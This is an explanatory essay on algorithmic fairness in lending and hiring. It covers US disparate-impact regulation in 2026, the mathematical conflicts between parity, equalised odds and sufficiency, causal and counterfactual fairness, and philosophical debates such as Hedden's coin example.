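The rule may soon disappear from federal regulations. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that unequal results can be evidence of intentional discrimination, but that employers should not be liable for unequal results alone, because such liability pressures them to make decisions based on race. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports.

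The EEOC plans to go further and withdraw its interpretive part of the Guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the agency expected to do so in November, with effect from January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. As of early December 2026, the rule therefore still appears to be in force as an EEOC guideline, although the Justice Department considers it unlawful.

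Withdrawing it would not repeal Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, which lets workers sue over practices with a disparate impact. A case on this kind of liability is on its way to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

A separate EEOC proposal would end the Guidelines' requirement that employers keep records of selection by race, sex and ethnic group. The National Law Review advises employers to keep the records anyway, because they may need them to defend themselves in court. Without such records, neither a regulator nor a rejected applicant could calculate the selection rates.

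## Is statistical independence the right relation for fairness to demand?

Even if a regulator has complete records of a bank's decisions and everyone agrees on what the rates in them mean, she still has to decide which rates, if any, fairness requires to be equal. She can't require all of them to be equal, because demographic parity, equalised odds and sufficiency conflict with one another when groups differ in how often they repay.

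### Why the criteria conflict

In the loan example, half of group A would repay and a quarter of group B. Statisticians call these shares the groups' base rates. In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that connects a group's base rate with its error rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Here p is the base rate, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of approved applicants who repay.

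The identity follows from counting. Among n applicants, pn would repay, and the bank approves TPR × pn of them. For each approved repayer there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of approved defaulters, and dividing that by the total of (1 − p)n defaulters gives FPR.

The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 in group A and 1/3 in group B, so if the groups have equal TPR and equal PPV, group A's FPR must be three times group B's. With TPR and PPV both at 80%, for example, FPR is 20% in group A and 6.7% in group B. Repayment rates among approved applicants therefore had to differ under Rule 2, which had equal error rates, and error rates had to differ under Rule 3, which had equal repayment rates. This is also how ProPublica and the defenders of COMPAS could both be right about their figures.

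There is an exception if no defaulter gets a loan, because FPR is then zero in both groups. For example, a bank could approve half the repayers in each group and nobody else. This would still violate sufficiency, which also requires the share of refused applicants who would have repaid to be the same in both groups. Here it is 33% in group A and 14% in group B. With unequal base rates, only a predictor that is always right (or always wrong) meets both equalised odds and sufficiency.

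Parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. As del Barrio and colleagues show, a group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the gap in approval rates is

(p for group A − p for group B) × (TPR − FPR).

Under Rule 2 the gap is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 percentage points. The bank could close it only by making TPR equal to FPR, which means lending to defaulters as readily as to repayers. Parity conflicts with sufficiency too. A group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its approved and refused members, weighted by its approval rate. Sufficiency makes both repayment rates equal across groups and parity makes the approval rate equal, so the two can hold together only if the base rates are equal.

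These identities don't depend on chance. They hold for limiting frequencies and consistent degrees of belief as well as for counts, because all three add up in the same way, so reinterpreting probability cannot remove the conflict. A smaller difference in base rates can make it less severe. If the base rates were 50% and 48%, and both groups had a true positive rate and a positive predictive value of 80%, the false positive rates would be 20% and 18.5%, a difference that a modest tolerance would allow.

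*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* also estimated what each criterion would cost a lender. Hardt and colleagues used about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 and assumed that lending is profitable if at least 82% of borrowers don't default. One cut-off for everybody gave 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal true positive rates gave 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Black applicants who would not default found it much harder to qualify than white ones with a single cut-off, while the reverse was true under demographic parity.

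All three criteria hold if the outcome and the prediction, taken together, are independent of group. *When fairness metrics fail* (2024) proves that this joint condition is sufficient, but stricter than necessary, to ensure that no group is at a disadvantage, which it defines in terms of people's utility. Parity alone is not sufficient. The joint condition requires equal base rates, so a bank can't achieve it just by changing whom it approves.

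### The same records from different causes

Even if the regulator settles on one criterion, that criterion may not distinguish between two lenders who behave quite differently. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases to show this. In both, half the applicants belong to a favoured group (A = 1) and half to another (A = −1), and 88% of the favoured group repay, compared with 12% of the other.

In the profiling case, the lender sees a measure of each applicant's financial activity that is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score is this measure plus A, so the lender adds a point for members of the favoured group and deducts one from everyone else. It can do this without recording group if it knows something like the languages people speak at home. In the wealth case, group affects wealth, and repayment depends only on wealth, so the most accurate score is wealth itself.

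In both cases an applicant with score r repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)). Under profiling, two people from different groups whose financial activity is 0.5 get scores of 1.5 and −0.5, so the lender puts their chances of repaying at 95% and 27%. In the wealth case, two equally wealthy people always get the same score.

Hardt and colleagues proved that the joint distribution of group, score and repayment is the same for both lenders. An auditor who sees only those three things will therefore reach the same verdict on both, whichever criterion she uses. Both lenders violate equalised odds but satisfy sufficiency when it is applied to scores. Seeing the applicants' other features doesn't help her much unless she also knows what those features represent or makes assumptions about causes.

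The remedy for equalised odds, subtracting A from the score, is also the same in both cases. In the profiling case, this leaves only financial activity, so the profiling stops. In the wealth case, it makes a member of the favoured group score lower than an equally wealthy person from the other group. Some people will think this is justified, but it is a very different policy from ending profiling.

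*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) extends this point to all criteria that depend only on the joint distribution, proving that none can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor discriminates in the causal sense the paper defines. Two causal structures that differ in this way can give identical data only if there is an independence that the causal structure alone would not produce. Researchers often assume that such independences don't occur, but this one is to be expected when a lender builds the most accurate score, because the score will include everything group membership reveals about repayment.

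### Criteria that refer to causes

Kilbertus and colleagues draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They call a variable "resolving" if group membership influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women had a slightly higher rate. Someone who accepts choice of department as resolving will not count the overall gap as discrimination.

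A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows leads from group to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If wealth is resolving, the lender in the wealth case passes and the profiling lender fails. Forbidding unresolved discrimination is a causal counterpart of demographic parity if no variable is resolving, and of equalised odds if only the true outcome is. These counterparts are not equivalent to the originals. For example, if the region where people grow up affects both their religion and their income, and a bank lends according to income, approval rates may differ by religion although religion has no effect on anything the bank considers.

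Kilbertus and colleagues also define a criterion for proxies, which are effects of group membership, such as a person's name, that should not influence a decision. A predictor R does not discriminate by a proxy N if

P(R | do(N = n)) = P(R | do(N = n′)) for all n and n′,

where "do" means that we set the name ourselves instead of observing it. Suppose that having a certain kind of name lowers a credit record by five points, because earlier lenders disliked it, and that a bank adds up points. Deleting names from the files would leave those five points in place. The bank has to look at the name and add five points back. Deletion is enough only if the name doesn't affect anything else that the bank uses.

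Counterfactual fairness applies to each individual. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it is the same in the actual world as in a counterfactual world where she belonged to a different group. Formally,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a),

where X stands for her features, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction she would receive if we changed her group to a′ and let the effects follow. To calculate it, we infer her background circumstances from what we know about her, change her group, and work out her features again. If belonging to group B has reduced Maria's salary from £30,000 to £25,000, for example, the bank must make the same decision about her as it would have made if she had belonged to group A and earned £30,000.

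Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity. They show that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies parity, and that any algorithm satisfying parity can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial modification. Their argument requires group to be independent of people's background circumstances. In the example of region and religion, group depends on those circumstances, and the bank is counterfactually fair but violates parity. Parity also doesn't guarantee fairness to individuals before the modification. A bank that approves the richer half of group A and the poorer half of group B satisfies parity, but a rich member of group B would have got a loan if she had belonged to group A.

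These definitions are only as good as the causal model behind them. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that we have to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. For example, we have to decide whether Maria, if she had been a man, would have had the same job or the job that men from her school usually get.

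In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection, to treating sex as a cause with separable effects. A causal graph might have one arrow from sex to career objectives and another from sex to choice of department. Such graphs assume modularity, which means that we could in principle change one of these mechanisms without changing the others or the meaning of sex. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that social expectations about careers are part of what it is to be a woman in our society, just as certain beliefs and practices are part of belonging to a religion, not effects of it. If sex is like this, we can't remove its "effects" one at a time and still have the same attribute, and it becomes unclear what "the same person, but a man" means.

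One reply is to intervene on something more definite. Three years earlier, Kilbertus and colleagues had already separated attributes such as race, on which interventions are "notoriously difficult to conceptualize", from proxies that an investigator can change. The investigator can use the paired applications described earlier, changing only the name. This works even if sex is a bundle of social relations, but it detects only discrimination that operates through the name. We can't use it to decide whether lower pay for women should count against the bank.

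The objection barely applies to demographic parity, because an auditor who knows which group each person belongs to can compare the approval rates of women and men without imagining anyone in a different group.

### Choosing the wrong people

Parity can hide deliberate harm as well as the careless hiring described earlier. Suppose a bank that wants to harm group B can predict perfectly who will repay. It lends to half of each group, choosing the 300 repayers in group A and 200 people in group B who will all default. A year later, every borrower from group A has repaid and none from group B has, and the bank cites this as a reason to stop lending to group B.

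In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues call this trick a self-fulfilling prophecy. An organisation can do similar damage out of ignorance. In another of their examples, it looks for talented people by recruiting those who studied economics. The most talented students in one group go into finance, but in the other they go into science and engineering, so the organisation picks the wrong people from the second group even if it takes equal numbers. In a third example, an advertiser shows a product equally often inside and outside a group, but only the people it chooses inside the group are likely to want the product. A click on the advertisement may then be strong evidence of membership, even though parity holds.

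The bank would fail both equalised odds and sufficiency, since the true positive rates for the two groups are 100% and 0%, as are the repayment rates of its borrowers. *Machine learning fairness notions* says that people can game several fairness criteria this way, but that parity is particularly easy to game.

Dwork and colleagues proposed that a program should treat similar people similarly. If M(x) is the probability that it approves person x, and d(x, y) measures how different x and y are for the purpose in question, they require

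|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Two applicants who are 0.05 apart may then differ by at most five percentage points in their chances of approval. The malicious bank violates this condition, because repayers in group B are very similar to repayers in group A but have no chance of a loan. But somebody has to supply the distance measure d, and Hardt and colleagues doubt that a suitable one is easy to find.

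This condition implies parity only when the groups are alike. Suppose the members of one group are matched with the members of the other so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for distances of at most 1, this average is the largest gap in approval rates that the condition allows. If the average is 0.15, the rates may differ by up to 15 percentage points.

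*Fairness Through Awareness* is one of the main sources of the case against parity as a definition of fairness, but it also recommends parity as a safeguard when groups are far apart. In its example, a lender shows one advertisement to people with low credit scores and a better one to everyone else. A minority makes up 10% of the population but half of the people with low scores. If the lender replaces the first advertisement with a hostile one, it drives away nearly all of the minority while keeping most of its other customers, and it still treats similar people similarly. To prevent this, the paper suggests enforcing parity between the groups, still requiring that similar people within each group be treated similarly, and relaxing that requirement between groups.

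### Coins in two rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), asks whether a program must satisfy any of these criteria to be fair. He imagines that each person receives a coin labeled with its probability of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each coin as that person's score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no other method would predict better.

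In room A, 12 people have coins with a bias of 0.75 and eight have coins with a bias of 0.125. In room B, ten people have coins with a bias of 0.6 and ten have coins with a bias of 0.4. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, which gives these results:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
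| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Heads among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Heads among those predicted tails | 12.5% | 40% |

The program violates demographic parity, equalised odds and sufficiency (for yes-or-no predictions). Hedden lists 11 criteria from the literature, and the program violates ten of them, although the base rates are equal and it seems perfectly fair. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to even. The one criterion it satisfies is calibration within groups, since in each room 75% of people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and the other scores match in the same way. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

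Hedden's defence of calibration depends on reading it as a claim about chances. If we toss the coins and count the results, they match the labels exactly in all four sets of coins only about 0.6% of the time. Otherwise, the same fair program violates calibration too. Hedden recognises this problem and states all his criteria as expectations, because he thinks a lucky or unlucky run of tosses has no bearing on fairness.

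Hedden's example uses chances for the coins but actual frequencies for the rooms. Before people enter the rooms, everybody is equally likely to end up in either one, so by symmetry the expected rates are equal and the program satisfies every criterion. The violations appear only once we look at who is actually in each room. The division in the table would come up about once in 138 billion random assignments, although the share of people predicted to get heads would differ at least slightly between the rooms in 75% of them. A defender of the criteria could insist on using chances for both the coins and the rooms.

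This reply answers the example but probably not the argument behind it. If somebody deliberately sends the people with the clearest cases to room A, the expected rates differ too, yet the program still only reads labels. Any unfairness would lie in how that person filled the rooms.

Another reply is that borrowers don't carry labels. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarised a response to Hedden whose title includes "People are not coins". A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a bank estimates Maria's risk from the behaviour of other people, and her group may have affected her income, her address and how earlier lenders treated her. Hedden accepts that rooms are not like races in these ways, but answers that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary. He is right about the general claim, but his coin example can't refute the narrower claim that a criterion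 is necessary for certain programs, such as those that predict the behaviour of members of historically oppressed groups.

Hedden also has to say what chances are in cases where nothing is tossed. He suggests using the probabilities that a reasonable person familiar with the program would assign. Two reasonable people with different information could then disagree about whether a bank's scores are calibrated.

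*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* denies that calibration is necessary for fairness and allows for adjusting a program's results to counteract unequal false positive rates. Hedden himself describes an awkward case in which the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in one room has a bias of 0.1 and every coin in the other has a bias of 0.3. A calibrated program then has to score people by their room. If fairness also requires programs to ignore group membership, no program can be fair in this case. Hedden would rather drop that requirement than calibration.

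He does allow that violating one of the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness. The strength of that evidence depends on the groups. If thousands of people entered each room at random, a gap of ten points would be extremely unlikely, so an auditor who found one could infer that the rooms were somehow related to the coins, though she would still have to find out how.

### When parity is worth demanding

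Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, reconsiders the objections to parity in Dwork et al. and Hardt et al., and finds the case against it "rather weak". He thinks parity has a distinctive role in fairness, and the objections so far allow for this. Malicious selection shows that parity isn't sufficient for fairness, and the coin example suggests that it isn't always necessary, but it could still be the right requirement for some decisions.

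Unlike equalised odds and sufficiency, parity doesn't refer to the true outcome. This is an advantage when the record of outcomes is suspect, and *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity for such cases. Carey and Wu describe a program, used for about 200 million Americans a year, that helped decide which patients should get extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost, as a measure of how ill they were. But black patients faced more barriers to treatment, so they cost less than equally sick white patients. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 17.7% of the patients selected for extra care were black, and that correcting the bias would raise this to 46.5%. An auditor who used cost as the true outcome could have found equal error rates and missed the problem. Testing for parity might also have given the wrong answer, since the groups may differ in how ill they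 are, but it wouldn't have relied on cost as the true outcome.

This also weakens Hardt and colleagues' complaint that parity rules out a perfect predictor. If members of group B default more often because lenders charge them higher interest, a program that predicts defaults perfectly will pass that disadvantage on.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) traces the disagreement to assumptions about what lies behind the data. Some people believe that the groups are equal in the quality that matters, such as ability, whatever the records suggest. Others believe that the records are accurate. Both may want to avoid decisions that enlarge existing differences, which leads to demographic parity under the first belief and equalised odds under the second. That quality often can't be observed, so data may not settle which belief is right.

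*Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) gives a different moral test. Parity is appropriate if the benefit comes from the decision itself and everyone equally deserves it. Places on a free course might meet both conditions. Loans are less clear because a borrower who can't repay may end up worse off, so the loan's value to her depends on the outcome as well as the decision. If the benefit depends on neither, none of the usual criteria is appropriate.

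An institution can also use parity without treating it as part of what fairness means. Lenders can discriminate covertly by relying on features correlated with race, such as neighbourhood, and del Barrio and colleagues note that some authors consider parity better suited to detecting this. A gap in approval rates is then a reason to investigate. It will sometimes be a false alarm, as with the coins, and checking for a gap won't detect a lender that deliberately picks bad borrowers. Parity can also be a policy target, for instance when a government wants to reduce a group difference caused by past injustice. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* points out that an institution may enforce parity only partially because it has other goals, such as making a profit or saving more lives.

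In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) doubts that the debate about fair algorithms is the right one to have. He co-authored the textbook that sorted fairness criteria into three families, but he now writes that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". He argues that to judge the harm a system does, we have to look at the organisation that uses it and the politics around it. Two banks with identical approval rates, for example, could charge different interest or treat late payers very differently.

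This is a good reason to look beyond approval rates, but it isn't an objection to comparing rates in general. A regulator who takes Narayanan's advice could ask what share of each group's borrowers lost their homes within five years. She would still have to compare the groups and decide whether the bank was responsible for any difference.
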